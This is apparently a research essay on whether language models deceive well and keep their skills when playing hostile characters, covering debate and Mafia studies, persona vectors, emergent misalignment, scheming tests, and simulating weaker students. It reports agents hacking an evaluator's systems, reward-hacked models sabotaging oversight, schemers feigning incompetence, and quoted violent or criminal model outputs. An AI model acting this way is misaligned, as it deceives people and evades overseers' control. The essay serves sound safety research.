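Swapping removes the effect of the order but not the advantage of truth. Let h be a model's skill at defending right answers, f its skill at defending wrong ones, and T the help that an honest debater gets from the facts. A simple model of the debate is

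log odds that the honest side wins = T + h − f

Suppose the honest copy wins 69% of the debates, which is a log odds of 0.8. The two copies could be equally skilled, with the advantage of having the facts on one's side accounting for all 0.8. Or that advantage could account for only 0.3, and the model could be worse at defending falsehoods by 0.5. The win rate is the same either way. Researchers can learn more by having different models debate each other, because then they can see whether a model that gains skill on the honest side gains as much on the dishonest one.

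The paper's main finding, stated in its title, is that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers. If extra skill had raised h and f by the same amount, the two increases would have cancelled out and the judges would have been no more accurate. So either the models improved more on the honest side, or skilled debaters made better use of the facts, which would raise T. In the second case, a model could be just as skilled when lying as when honest, and still lose more often when lying as it got better at debating.

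The conspiracy experiments included something like a two-part debate. After GPT-4o without safeguards had persuaded people of a theory, another copy refuted the first copy's false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But the second copy had an advantage, because the researchers told people that the first had misled them, and the first had no chance to reply.

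### Hidden-role games

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the party game Mafia to one discussion and vote among three players. A mafioso has killed a villager in the night, and a detective has found out who did it. The two of them and one surviving villager discuss the killing for two rounds, in messages of up to 200 characters, and then vote on whom to arrest. The mafioso and the detective usually vote against each other, so the villager decides the game.

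Ten models played all three roles in 140 combinations, with 100 games per combination. The mafioso won 35.4% of the time. He would have won half the games if the villager had tossed a coin, so something favoured the detective. The detective may have had an advantage because he knows exactly who the mafioso is and only has to say so convincingly. The models may also be worse at lying than at telling the truth. The average is consistent with either explanation.

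Costa and Vicente describe the games with a short formula, in which p is the mafioso's chance of winning:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = v(m − d)

Here m is one model's skill at deceiving as the mafioso, d is another's skill at revealing the truth as the detective, and v is the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If m equals d, or if v is zero, the villager's vote is a coin toss. With v = 1, the mafioso's average win rate of 35.4% means d exceeds m by about 0.6. If a villager with v = 2 listened to the same two players, the mafioso would win only 23% of the time.

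A model's record as the mafioso therefore depends heavily on which model plays the villager, because a weak villager can make any liar look good. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, no better than chance. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 told the detective it was inclined to believe her, then voted to arrest her.

The formula has no separate term for the rules, so any built-in advantage for the detective ends up in d. The panel correction accounts for this by comparing each model with the panel average in each role. Suppose the ten models average 0 for m and 0.6 for d. A model with m = 0.3 and d = 0.9 scores lower as a mafioso than as a detective, but it is 0.3 above average in both roles. A model with m = 0 and d = 1.2 is average as a mafioso and 0.6 above average as a detective, so it does look lopsided.

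Costa and Vicente report that models specialised in particular roles, which counts against the idea that a single general ability decides everything. But d partly measures whether a detective speaks up at all, which is much simpler than arguing well. GPT-5 Mini, the best detective, announced what it knew in the first round in 99.8% of games. In 69.9% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B, the worst, never revealed that it was the detective.

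The formula is also less accurate than it first appears. Costa and Vicente tested it on combinations of models that they had left out when fitting it, and its average squared error was 77% smaller than that from always predicting 50%. But 50% is a poor guess, because mafiosi win only 35.4% of the time. The published figures imply that always predicting 35.4% would give an average squared error of about 0.0099, compared with 0.0073 for the formula. The formula's error is only about a quarter smaller than that, though some of its remaining error comes from luck in the games. The scores can show large differences between models, but a small difference between a model's two roles may mean little.

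Research on Among Us has focused on how models deceive. According to *Lies We Can See* (2026), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used the game to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that models mostly equivocated and seldom lied outright. Neither result shows whether a model plays Impostor as well as it plays Crewmate.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, models made false statements in 94% of the conversations where they defended a wrong answer. The task may explain the difference, because an Impostor can survive by being vague about where it was, while a persuader has to give reasons for a particular answer. A model that lies well in one setting may therefore have had little practice at the kind of lying another requires.

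### Lying with permission

The studies differ on how much telling the truth helps a model, and most of the difference comes from whom the models were trying to fool. Quiz takers already knew many of the answers, and people with firm, correct beliefs resisted falsehoods. People who were unsure about a conspiracy theory or a physics question had little basis for resisting. These results can be explained without assuming that a model is less competent when it lies. When people took both sides of the same task, telling the truth helped them at least as much as it helped the models.

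The evidence conflicts more on whether models lose influence as they keep lying to the same people. Claude's false answers lost influence over ten quiz questions, but GPT-4.5's did not over five conversations when students received no feedback. Quiz takers may have noticed Claude's false answers on questions they already knew. Jones and colleagues had their advisers defend answers the student agreed with as often as answers the student rejected, which gave students fewer clues that an adviser was lying. Longer experiments could settle this, which matters because a schemer may have to deceive the same people for months.

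All these models also had permission to lie. Jones and colleagues told theirs that the participants had agreed to temporary deception and would learn the truth afterwards. Costello and colleagues allowed theirs to invent evidence. In Mafia, lying is part of the game. These models are more like an actor hired to play a thieving bookkeeper in a training exercise for auditors than like an actual thief.

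The results therefore count strongly against the view that chat models can't deceive people well, at least in short conversations. They are weaker evidence about how well a model can play a character who means harm. Researchers could test this by having a model defend the same false answer once as an actor with no harmful intent and once as a swindler, and checking how often it really tried as the swindler.

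## Whether skills gained in assistant training carry over to hostile characters

A model can learn from ordinary text how to lie about a quiz answer, but the skills needed to repair a large program over several hours come much more from its training as the Assistant. A scheming character would need those same skills to hide a flaw in the program, and would have them only if the training had improved the whole model rather than just the Assistant character.

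Let τ again be the share of the post-training gain that a character can use. If τ is close to 1 for every character, a model that turns hostile should lose no skill. If only the Assistant can use the gain, a hostile character should fall back towards the base model's ability, more on some tasks than on others. It should still recall the date of a battle, which the model learned in pretraining, but be much worse at long programming tasks.

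### Finding characters inside the network

As a network processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that a trait such as flattery often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. They can therefore check whether post-training built the Assistant from new directions or from ones shared with other characters.

The persona vectors of Chen and colleagues (2025) are the simplest example. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of a trait, such as "evil". Researchers collect answers in which the model shows the trait and answers in which it doesn't, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

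v = mean(h | evil) − mean(h | not evil)

Adding a multiple of the persona vector for evil to a model's activations while it writes makes its character more evil, and subtracting it makes the character less so. According to Marks and colleagues, the same vectors are involved whether a prompt, a few examples or further training brought out the trait, so a prompted villain and a trained one share some internal mechanisms.

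*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) maps 275 roles in three open-weight models. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five prompts. The researchers kept the answers in which the model actually played the role and averaged their activations to get a vector for that role. In all three models, the direction along which these vectors differed most ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants, with the Assistant at the far professional end. The Assistant Axis is the average for the Assistant minus the average for the other roles, and it points in roughly this direction.

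When Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base model of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly identical directions. Pushing base models along the axis made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. So the Assistant looks largely like a helpful professional the base model could already write.

A villain isn't necessarily at the opposite end from the Assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. In Qwen 3 32B, the hacker, spy, saboteur and smuggler stood out on a separate direction, which ran from empathetic roles to blunt ones. A saboteur might therefore be as businesslike as the Assistant but colder.

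The directions that distinguish characters account for just 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat answers. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answer. If the rest includes a model's command of Python, changing the character could leave that skill intact. This evidence is only suggestive, since a small change in activations can have a large effect on what a model writes.

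Lu and colleagues also tested the models' abilities while keeping the models close to the Assistant. Whenever the activations fell below a set level on the axis, the researchers moved them back up to it. This cut harmful answers to prompts with a harmful persona by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Developers can therefore suppress harmful characters without losing general skill. But the models took the ability tests as the Assistant, so their scores don't measure how well a harmful character does mathematics. It would be more informative to push a model away from the Assistant and then give it the mathematics problems. The push would have to be gentle, because a strong one degrades the model's writing in general.

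### What post-training changes

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. One trained on a base model usually still works well on the post-trained version. Most of the concepts the model uses to play the Assistant therefore seem to come from pretraining, where it also uses them for other characters.

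Marks and colleagues cite a study by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which less than 1% of features appeared only after post-training. Such features often concern refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that divide a conversation into turns. None of these is obviously related to programming skill. However, Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may tend to overlook the new ones. A model could also become more skilled by connecting old features in new ways.

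The coin-toss test is better evidence that post-training changes the model as a whole, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for harmless tasks affected the user's words. Marks and colleagues also gave the model the opening of a document on how to make anthrax, with no user or Assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject.

Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one explanation, in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. If so, the model is not a neutral predictor that gives every character the same abilities without changing its aims. Leakage also makes it more plausible that skills spread to other characters. If a preference that developers trained into the Assistant can affect the user's half of a conversation, a programming skill might reach a saboteur in the same way, though the saboteur would then also have some of the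 Assistant's scruples.

### Training that turns a model hostile

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

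Most answers remained harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the well-known figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen because they produced interesting behaviour. On the 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, 6% of answers were misaligned.

These models are useful here because nobody trained them to play capable villains, so any skill their hostile character has beyond writing insecure code must come from the original model.

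In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced where the character comes from. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it became misaligned. Weakening the ten features with the strongest effects made the misaligned models behave better.

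The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training on bad conduct strengthened features for deception and manipulation and weakened those for the Assistant's identity. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

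The hostile character therefore comes largely from pretraining, as the persona selection model would predict. We can't infer from this whether the character can use skills the Assistant learned in later training.

Some evidence suggests that a model's character can change separately from its skills. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models at intervals during training on insecure code. In the seven training runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding skill before the misalignment appeared. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a similar separation in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers trained the model by adding an adjustment to the network, and they could limit how complex that adjustment was. When they allowed more complex adjustments, broad misalignment fell almost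 to zero and below the rate of insecure code.

The hostile character can also disappear quickly. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the measured misalignment by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. This could have returned the model to a character it had already learned, since so few examples could hardly have taught it a new one.

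### Do hostile models keep their skills?

The usual check is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave it to models from four families after training on insecure code. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, used it on two smaller models they had trained on answers written by an "evil" character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) covers a model trained to make false claims about Brexit or Germany's Cannabis Act.

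| Study | Models | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Vicente | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models | No detectable loss; lowest estimates about 2.3 points down | GPT-4o perfect on a simple look-up task |
| Su and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B | Almost no change | Not measured |
| *Knowingly Wrong* | Qwen3.6-27B | No change | Down 5 to 8 points compared with training on true claims |

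Su and colleagues also trained the same two models on incorrect advice without an evil character behind it. The models' MMLU scores fell across all subject areas, but they showed almost no misalignment. Hostility and loss of knowledge can therefore occur separately, so a model can become hostile and still keep its knowledge.

The steady MMLU score doesn't show that hostile characters keep the skills gained in assistant training. A model learns most of the facts it needs for MMLU in pretraining, so its score should hold up whether or not those later skills carry over. Following detailed instructions depends much more on assistant training, and it is the only ability in the table that declined. The decline could reflect a loss of skill, or a less obliging character who understands an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs but doesn't bother to follow it.

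The hostile character may also have answered very few of the questions. If he wrote 10% of a model's answers and got 60% of them right, while the Assistant got 80% of the rest right, the overall score would drop only from 80% to 78%. With 228 questions, chance could explain even the 2.3-point drops that Costa and Vicente found in two models. Such a test could easily miss a hostile character who was a quarter less accurate than the Assistant. He also has little chance to show himself when the answer is a single letter.

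Poor scores can mislead too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' misaligned models had an accuracy of 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and that the original model did better. But a schemer may endorse a popular belief he knows is false, and that lie would lower his score. To measure his skill, researchers need tasks in which he gains by getting things right, such as making a sabotaged program pass its tests.

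### Crude villains and quieter ones

The best-known examples of emergent misalignment are blatant. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Schreiber and Goldstein asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. In the completion from a version trained on secure code, it would end the friendship, while in the one from the version trained on insecure code, it would track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

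Costa and Vicente think that training of this kind also damages a model's ability to play characters. They asked models to play 100 people and answer 30 questions about morality as each one, on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating every question ten times. The original GPT-4o chose one of the ends of the scale, 0 or 5, in 19% of its answers. This rose to 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code also made the answers less stable. The same person's answers to the same question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 cases after training on secure code.

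GPT-4o could still use the scale, since it still made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table. If Costa and Vicente are right, a model can keep its knowledge while its characters become coarser and less consistent. That would seriously handicap a schemer who has to keep up the same pretense for weeks. But training on secure code accounts for much of the damage, and answering a questionnaire is very different from actually deceiving someone.

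A prompted villain may not have this handicap, since a prompt leaves the network unchanged. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that in emergently misaligned models, a question's distance from the training data, measured in the network's activations, helps predict how harmful the answer will be. When the researchers instead told four models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harmfulness ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 and averaged −0.08. Training and prompting seem to produce different kinds of villain, so the clumsiness of trained villains is weak evidence about prompted ones.

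Crude training examples may also partly explain why misaligned models misbehave so openly. Wang and colleagues compared models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, with models trained on subtly wrong advice full of technical detail. The second group was slightly more misaligned overall but less likely to recommend crimes or give absurd answers. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks. The model scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, yet it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often than before, which is much closer to scheming than openly recommending bank robbery.

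However, quiet misconduct doesn't always involve a plan. *Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Only 0.1% of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, but adding a system prompt about coding brought the misalignment back on two of them. An examiner who asked the questions without that prompt would have passed the model. It may have learned to behave well in contexts like those of its later training, without any character deciding to hide.

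Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, report a similar ambiguity. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad conduct. Of the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. The claim to be aligned could be a lie, or the training could have changed the models' advice without changing how they describe themselves.

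*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested for scheming more directly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on its tests of scheming and of pretending to be aligned, both before and after training on synthetic records of tool use. The model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of test scenarios before this training and in about 24% after it, while blackmail stayed below 3%. These tests measure the model's tendency to misbehave, so they leave open how well it could scheme if it tried.

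### Old skills or new ones

Whether a hostile character has the Assistant's skills may depend on where those skills came from. Marks and colleagues describe a common view among developers that post-training mostly elicits abilities the model already had. Guo and colleagues' work on encryption schemes supports this view, but Donoway and colleagues' work on chess puzzles counts against it.

One way to check whether a base model already has a skill is to let it try many times. Suppose it solves a difficult problem in 2% of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If reinforcement learning (training by reward) then raises its success rate to 60%, the training has made an existing skill more reliable. Some studies of this kind suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common.

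*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the version trained by reinforcement learning. If so, a model playing a villain might need only the right opening words to reason as well as it does when playing the Assistant. But words that lead to careful working on a mathematics problem might not do so in a con man's letter.

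Theory also suggests that reinforcement learning builds on abilities the base model already has. A model can't learn from a reward it never receives. If a solution requires 20 correct choices and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves more generally that when the model gets a reward only for the final outcome, any method may in the worst case need exponentially many rewarded attempts to improve much on the base model.

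Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to the dispute depends on what the base model can do. She proposes two measurements: whether the model ever produces a whole solution in a feasible number of attempts, and whether it can do each step on its own. If the model sometimes produces the whole solution, training only has to make that solution more frequent. A model that can do each step but can't combine them has to learn to combine them, and one that can't do some of the steps has to learn those steps. Qu tested this framework with artificial tasks on three small models, so its usefulness for large assistants is still uncertain.

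A skill's origin doesn't settle which characters can use it. Post-training may have taught only the Assistant to draw on a skill the base model already had. Other characters may also be able to use a skill the Assistant learned from scratch, just as someone who learns to touch-type by writing love letters can type a blackmail note just as fast. But the origin does affect how hard it would be to give the skill to a villain. If the base model already had it, a good prompt or a few hundred examples might bring it out in him. If the Assistant learned it from scratch, the villain will have it only if the network stored it where he can use it, or if somebody trains him too.

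### Misconduct without a villain

Misbehavior by agents working on difficult tasks does not necessarily show that skills carry over from the Assistant to a hostile character. When Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in its simulated business, for example, it was presumably using abilities that Anthropic had trained into the Assistant. But it may have been the Assistant throughout, acting as a loyal employee with few scruples about outsiders, in which case no skills had to transfer to another character.

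During an evaluation of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

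An agent that acts criminally to do well in a test isn't clearly a villain either. Both cases show that an AI system can use considerable skill against people outside the task it was given, but neither lets us compare a villain with a helper, because there is no record of the two attempting the same thing. Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether goal-directed behaviour like Claude's always originates in the Assistant. It might come from another character playing the Assistant, or from the network without involving a character at all.

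### How to measure the carry-over

DecoRayder, a LessWrong contributor, asked whether the default character that developers train into a model affects how well the model can apply its abilities in deceptive roles. The only answers DecoRayder found were about how much users trust different characters. A direct experiment would teach the Assistant character a skill that no other character could have learned, then test whether other characters can use it.

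An invented programming language would suit this test because it could not appear in the pretraining text. The researchers would teach the model the language only through conversations in which the Assistant writes programs in it. They would then give the same programming problems to the Assistant, to a neutral character such as a bored clerk, and to a saboteur who needs the programs to work for his own scheme. They would score each program by whether it passes its tests, so nobody would have to judge how well the model plays each character.

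The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Character | Success before training | Success after training | Gain in log odds | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 10% | 80% | 3.6 | 1 |
| Bored clerk | 10% | 70% | 3.0 | 0.85 |
| Saboteur | 10% | 50% | 2.2 | 0.61 |

Comparing the clerk with the Assistant shows how much skill the model loses when it plays another character, and comparing the saboteur with the clerk shows how much more it loses when the character is hostile. The researchers would also have to check that the saboteur was really trying.

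Parts of this experiment already exist. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 harmless answers to the same prompts without it. The trigger switched the evil character on and off in a single model. Someone could teach such a model the new language with the trigger absent and test it with the trigger present.

Training can attach a habit to one named character. Berglund and colleagues (2023), whose work Marks and colleagues describe, trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The model presumably knew German already, so it learned a new habit rather than a new skill.

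A low score for the saboteur could mean either that the skill did not carry over to him or that the model wrote him as someone who lacks it. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could make Alice lie, or it could make the model switch to Bob. Similarly, a model might write a saboteur who fails because he has never heard of the new language. The researchers could test for this by adding to his description that he is fluent in the language. If his score then rose to the clerk's, the skill had been available to him all along, and the model had written him without it.

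## Whether larger models play characters better, hostile ones included

The comparisons so far have mostly kept the model the same and changed the character it plays. Developers also change the model, often by making it larger. If one model writes a clumsy saboteur, its successor may write a competent one.

A larger model could portray villains better without closing the gap between its villains and its heroes. Suppose a small model scores 40 when it plays heroes and 30 when it plays villains. If a larger one scores 60 and 40, its villains have improved by 10 points, but the gap has doubled. Researchers therefore need to check both whether portrayals improve with size and whether hostile characters catch up with cooperative ones.

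### Separating size from everything else

A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, usually billions of them. Newer models are often larger than older ones, but their developers may also have trained them on better text and given them more post-training. If a new model plays Iago better than one from three years earlier, its size may explain little of the improvement.

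Comparing models from the same family removes many of these differences, because the developer usually trains them on similar text with similar methods. But the developer may still post-train the small version differently from the large one. Companies also seldom publish the sizes of their closed models, so researchers often have to infer relative size from names like "Mini".

### Why rare characters should lag behind

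In pretraining, a model reduces its average error over all the text it reads. Halving its error on a type of character who speaks a quarter of the lines lowers that average far more than halving its error on one who speaks a fortieth. A small model should therefore learn the common types first. Once a larger model has learned most of what it can about the common types, a larger share of its remaining error comes from rare ones, so it has to get better at predicting those to keep improving.

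In the collection of novels that Yi and colleagues used, moral paragons are about nine times as common as villains. As an illustration, suppose that a model's error on a type of character falls as the 0.1 power of n, the number of examples it has read:

error = c · n^(−0.1)

The model's error on villains is then 9^0.1, or about 1.25, times its error on paragons. If the developer multiplies the amount of text by 1,000, both errors halve. For example, errors of 0.40 on paragons and 0.50 on villains become 0.20 and 0.25. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 when measured as a difference but stays the same when measured as a ratio, since the error on villains is still 25% higher.

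The power of 0.1 is an assumption and may not hold for real training text. A villain uses the same grammar as an honest character, and much of the same knowledge of banks, trains and other people. The model can learn all this from honest characters' lines, so its extra error on villains could be much smaller than 25%. But if most villains in the training text are caricatures, more examples will mainly make the model better at writing caricatures.

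The formula also describes the effect of adding text, not parameters. Training a larger network on the same text gives it no new examples of villains, though it may learn more from each one. Post-training can then change the result, as it seems to have done with OLMo-3.1-32B, which portrayed villains much less faithfully after preference training.

### Imitating ordinary people

*SimBench* covers the widest range of sizes, with 45 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Each model predicts how a group of people divided among the answers to a multiple-choice question. The questions come from 20 datasets, on subjects that include moral dilemmas and risky bets. If P is the real division of answers, Q the model's prediction and U an equal split, the score is

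S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of people who would have to change their answer to turn one division into the other. Suppose 70% of people would divert a runaway train and 30% would not. An equal split is wrong by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts 60% is wrong by 10 and scores 50, while one that predicts 95% is wrong by 25 and scores −25. (The published scores use the average of the denominator over each dataset.)

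In the four families with several sizes, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each doubling in size added a similar amount. Here are some of the scores:

| Family | Version | Scores by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Post-trained | 3 billion: −12.0; 32 billion: 23.8; 72 billion: 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Predictor | 32 billion: 12.3; 72 billion: 13.3 |
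| OLMo 2 | Predictor | 13 billion: 13.8; 32 billion: 15.9 |

The trend is only approximate. Post-trained Qwen2.5 gained about 10 points per doubling between 3 and 32 billion parameters, but about 3 per doubling after that. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so even its predictions were closer to an equal split than to people's real answers.

The effect of post-training also depends on model size. Above about 10 billion parameters, post-trained models did better than the predictors they came from, except that the OLMo 2 predictors did better than their post-trained versions at both 7 and 13 billion. Post-trained models also seemed to gain more from each increase in size. The method could explain part of this, because the researchers read the predictors' probabilities directly but asked the post-trained models to write out percentages. A small model may predict people's answers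 reasonably well but be bad at expressing those predictions as numbers.

Post-training helped on questions with broad agreement, by as much as 40 points where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The benefit disappeared when disagreement reached about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is an equal split. Averaged over all the questions, post-training directly added about 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and took away about 1.7 points because their predictions became less varied.

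Larger models may do better on *SimBench* mainly because they know more. Across eight models, *SimBench* scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, but at only 0.48 with scores on a test of competition mathematics. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering lowered its *SimBench* score slightly, to 39.5.

Predicting how a crowd will answer is also a long way from playing one person in a conversation.

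### Staying in character

Larger models seem to play characters better. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 14 billion parameters on CharacterEval, a Chinese test of role-play. With a baseline method, the larger model had a higher average score (2.94 versus 2.68) and was much better at behaving like the character (3.60 versus 2.96), but it scored lower for bringing up what the character knows.

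The researchers also steered each model towards the character's profile as it wrote, which raised the smaller model's average by 0.17 and the larger one's by 0.32. The larger model may have held more information about the characters than it had been using, much as Qwen3-8B played villains better once Jun and colleagues amplified the villains' profiles.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested whether models could stay in character for more than 100 rounds of conversation. They used small and large versions of Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen 3 (4 and 30 billion) and Llama-Nemotron (8 and 49 billion), along with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The eight characters included HAL 9000 and Gaston, the vain hunter who pursues Belle.

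The models gradually went back to sounding like the Assistant, especially when users gave them ordinary tasks such as planning a holiday. For example, when the larger Gemma model first played the vampire Lestat, it responded with relish and some anatomical detail to a question about killing someone painfully. After 102 rounds, it refused to answer the same question.

Larger models drifted less, though even the largest drifted. Models generally followed instructions worse in character than as themselves, and this gap was smaller for larger models. That supports the symmetric view, since it suggests that more of a large model's skill is available to characters other than the Assistant. But the statistical analysis grouped the models into three sizes, and Gemini was the only one in the largest group, so some of the trend may reflect other differences between Gemini and the open models.

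The study can't show whether larger models narrow the gap between villains and other characters, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues average each model's results over the characters and each character's results over the models. We can't tell, for example, whether HAL gained as much from a larger model as Juno MacGuff, a witty teenager.

Some aspects of role-play may not depend on size at all. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models from six families in the way that Costa and Vicente later tested emergently misaligned ones, by having them answer moral questions repeatedly as each of 100 people. They measured a model's moral robustness as

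R = 1/σ̄

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation of its repeated answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an R of about 108, so its answers typically varied by less than a hundredth of a point on a scale from 0 to 5. Grok 4's R was about 3.3, which means its answers varied by about 0.3 of a point.

Model family explained 96% of the variation in robustness (measured on a logarithmic scale), and size had no systematic effect. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training largely determines how steady a model's answers are. A schemer that has to tell the same story every time might therefore benefit more from the right post-training than from a larger model.

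*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* also measured moral susceptibility, which is how much a model's answers change from one persona to another. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04 and was unrelated to robustness, so the steadier models weren't simply giving the same answers for every persona. An earlier version of the paper's abstract reported a clear effect of size on susceptibility. In the later version, susceptibility rises by only 0.056 for each step up within a series of models, which could be chance (p = 0.15). One of those steps, from DeepSeek V3 to V3.1, is to a newer model, not a larger one.

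Neither measure shows how well the models played their parts, because a model could give each person distinct and consistent opinions that the person would never hold.

### Playing someone less able

More capable models can be worse at imitating people who know less than they do. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) tests how closely models match the attitudes and behaviour of ordinary computer users. GPT-4.1 scored 50.4, the lowest of twelve models, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored 61.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored highest, at 63.6, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash at 58.5. GPT-4.1 was one of the best models on *SimBench*, so it isn't bad at imitating people in general. It may be too careful to imitate someone who reuses one password everywhere, but these scores alone can't confirm that.

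Researchers who want models to play students have the same difficulty. A broadly capable model has to act like someone who only partly understands the subject, which Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They say the model's fluency can hide how its mistakes differ from a real student's.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve 100 school mathematics problems while playing a weak student. The instructions described the student's difficulties and told the model to make realistic mistakes. In some tests they added an example of a weak student's work, and in others they had the model check its answer against the description and revise it. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama 3.1 got the right answer.

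| Parameters | As itself | As weak student | With an example | After revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 75% | 46% | 62% | 46% |
| 70 billion | 92% | 79% | 69% | 50% |

With only the description, the smaller and larger models lowered their performance by similar amounts in log odds (1.2 and 1.0). The smaller model's accuracy fell by more percentage points (29, compared with 12), but the larger model started closer to 100%. With an example, the larger model lowered its performance much more than the smaller one (1.6, compared with 0.6), and the same was true after revising (2.4, compared with 1.3). So the larger Llama could play a weak student at least as well, but it needed more help to do so.

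OpenAI's o1 got 99% of the problems right under every set of instructions. When playing a weak student, it reasoned quite differently than when playing a strong one, but it still reached the right answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99% to 74% with the description alone and to 27% after revising. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may find the task easier.

To play a weak student convincingly, a model must do more than score low. *Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) sets the harder goal of suppressing some skills while leaving the others intact. For example, a student who can't divide fractions should still be able to add whole numbers. Similarly, a schemer who pretends not to understand a security flaw will arouse suspicion if the rest of his programming suddenly gets worse too.

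### Do villains catch up with heroes?

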